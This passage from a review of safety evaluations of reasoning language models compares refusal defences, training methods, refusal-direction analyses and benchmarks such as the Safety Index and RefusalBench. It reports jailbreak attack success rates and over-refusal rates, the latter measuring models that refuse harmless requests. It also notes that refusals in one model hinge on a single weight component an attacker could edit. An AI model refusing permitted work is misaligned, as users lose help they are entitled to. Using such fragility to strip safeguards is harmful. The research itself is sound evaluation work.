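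| Model | All changes per trace | Changes that affected the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 → 0.72 | 0.10 → 0.07 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 → 0.56 | 0.19 → 0.03 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 → 0.12 | 0.14 → 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 → 0.17 | 0.09 → 0.05 |

Both exceptions were in GPT-OSS-20B. With SafeRemind, the number of changes that affected the model's answer rose from 0.09 to 0.13 per trace, and with PSR it stayed nearly the same.

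Ri and colleagues take the falling counts as evidence that the defences lower ASR by suppressing what little deliberation there was. This fits their earlier finding that traces mostly continue as they began, since a trace that opens with a safety warning tends to continue that way. It also fits the results for Phi-4-Reasoning, where the counts and the balanced rate both fell.

Olmo-3-7B-Think fits less well. SafeRemind cut the model's changes of stance by 79%, yet its balanced rate rose from 54.1% to 61.3% and its d′ from 0.26 to 0.58. The count can fall because a model has improved, since a model that identifies a harmful request immediately doesn't need to change its stance. In GPT-OSS-20B, SafeRemind increased the changes that mattered, but the balanced rate improved by only half a point.

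The share of changes that affect the answer is more informative than the count, because it shows whether the model still responds when its reasoning changes direction. In Phi-4-Reasoning with SafePath, this share rose from about 21% to 42%. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, it fell from 13% to 5%. A tester should report the share along with both error rates, and check that enough changes remain to estimate it. At 0.05 answer-affecting changes per trace, a thousand traces contain only about 50.

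### Training on the model's own traces or on borrowed ones

Ri and colleagues repeated the first-token probe and the stance-change test on the trained models, and the results depended on which model had written the training traces. After training with ThinkSafe or STAIR, which use the model's own traces, the probe predicted refusals about as well as before, and stance changes became rarer whether or not they affected the answer. After training with STAR-1 or SafeKey, which use another model's traces, the probe's AUROC fell by 0.11 on average. Stance changes became rarer overall, but those that affected the answer remained about as common.

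If the first token predicts less and the changes that matter survive, more of the decision may happen during the reasoning, which could be good news for borrowed traces. But the AUROC would also be lower if the model's refusals had simply become more random. Resampling answers from fixed traces would distinguish these explanations, since purely random refusals would vary even after the same trace.

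The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the traces' source. STAR-1 and SafeKey updated all of the model's weights, while ThinkSafe and STAIR used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals fixed. Full training may disturb the early signal more, regardless of where the traces came from. SafeKey also extends STAR-1's data, so the borrowed group is nearly one data set tested twice. R1-ACT might have helped because it combines LoRA with ready-made traces, but Ri and colleagues left it out of this analysis because it had failed as a defence. The cleanest test would train the same model twice in the same way on the same requests, once with its own traces and once with borrowed ones.

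Neither kind of training reliably improved decisions. Among the methods that use the model's own traces, ThinkSafe raised Qwen3-8B's balanced rate by 8.7 points and STAIR lowered it by 3.1.

### Comparing training methods from the same starting point

Ri and colleagues applied each defence to models that already had safety training. Nguyen and colleagues instead started from three base models and trained each in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate good answers. Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning adds an explanation of why the request is safe or harmful before each decision. The third method, ORPO, trains the model on pairs of answers.

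The cells give ASR on 420 StrongREJECT prompts, some of them disguised, and ORR on the 250 harmless requests in XSTest:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 / 6.0 | 72.1 / 0.4 | 33.3 / 17.2 |
| Supervised | 34.3 / 59.6 | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.4 / 62.4 |
| With reasoning | 6.7 / 42.8 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 4.3 / 24.0 |
| ORPO | 1.2 / 34.4 | 0.0 / 31.6 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

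Adding reasoning to supervised fine-tuning lowered both errors in all three models. Gemma fine-tuned with reasoning had an ASR 64 points lower than the base model's and an ORR only 0.4 points higher. These results are evidence against the claim that safety training always reduces one error by increasing the other. The results are less clear on WildJailbreak, where adding reasoning lowered ASR by 2.5 points in Llama and 5.6 in Gemma but made no significant difference in Qwen.

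The over-refusal rates come from phrase matching, which can miss refusals, so Gemma's 0.8% may be too low. But the phrase list caught many refusals from Llama and Qwen after the same training, so missed refusals probably don't explain the whole difference. ORPO's results are also harder to compare with the others. ORPO requires answer pairs, so it was trained on 11,179 prompts from a safety data set, while the other two methods used 4,000 safety prompts and 16,000 everyday ones.

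Nguyen and colleagues also examined what each method had changed inside the models. They calculated a refusal direction at every layer and measured its length relative to the typical activations there. In Llama and Qwen, the length peaked in the later middle layers after supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, but rose gradually, without a sharp peak, after training with reasoning. In all three models, the directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from training with reasoning.

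A refusal can depend on only a few parts of the network even when its direction spreads across the layers. When the researchers used activation patching to find which components cause refusals in the reasoning-trained Llama, a single component in layer 31 dominated, with an effect of +0.90 on their scale. An attacker who can edit the weights might therefore need to change very little. In the Gemma versions trained with supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, by contrast, all the components tested had moderate effects. These were also the two Gemma versions that refused about a third of the harmless requests.

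They conclude that no method had all three properties they wanted: refusals that don't depend on a few fragile components, safety gains that don't reduce general ability, and behaviour that developers can correct with small, targeted edits. The first and third are in tension, since a refusal spread over many components is harder both to remove and to adjust. But results from three methods on three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters can't show that the properties are incompatible. They did not test preference training on reasoning, which would combine the study's two most successful ingredients. STAIR does something similar, and its poor results on GPT-OSS-20B suggest that the combination is not enough by itself.

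### Refusals in deployed systems

A test of a hosted model measures the provider's whole system, which often includes a filter that blocks requests or answers independently of the model. Suppose the filter blocks 90 of 100 harmful requests and the model refuses 5 of the other 10. If switching off the reasoning made the model refuse all 10, its refusals would double, but the system's refusal rate would rise only from 95% to 100%. A tester could easily mistake a large effect of reasoning for a small one.

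Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Safety Index in December 2026. The index combines five evaluations, including versions of FORTRESS and OR-Bench and a new test of common adversarial techniques. It tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, and it separates refusals by the model from refusals by the provider's interface. This setup reflects what a determined user would face, but it also means that a gap between a proprietary model and an open-weight one may come from the provider's filter rather than the training.

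The index averages the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones, but gives refusals more weight because it covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. With this extra weight, over-refusal lowers the score less. For instance, if the average counted harmful requests twice, a model that refused everything would score 66.7%, ahead of the 64.5% that the ThinkSafe version of Qwen3-8B would get from Ri and colleagues' rates. Anyone using a weighted score to choose a model should look at the two rates behind it.

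*RefusalBench*, a May 2026 test of 19 frontier models, found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6% on the same biological research prompts. Its main measure is Youden's J, the refusal rate on dangerous requests minus the rate on harmless ones, which ranks models in the same order as the balanced rate. Nine models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts, but they differed widely on the harmless ones. According to the leaderboard, Grok 4.20 refused 3% of the harmless prompts and Kimi K2.6 refused 91%. The dangerous set has only 15 prompts, so it can identify models that fail badly but can't rank the good ones.

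The same test found that the odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's interface than elsewhere (95% interval 5.7 to 77.6, allowing for repeated measurements of the same models). Of those refusals, 99.8% carried the same reason code, and *RefusalBench* attributes them to the way users reach the models, not to the models' weights. Comparing a model before and after training through such an interface could show no change because the interface's filter had stayed the same, or a large change because the provider had updated the filter.

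Developers can run the comparison without the filter. The most useful comparison would appear in the system card, where a developer reports a model's safety tests. It would give ASR and ORR for the same requests with thinking on and off, and report the model's refusals separately from the filter's. It would also include a second run with thinking on, as a control for chance.
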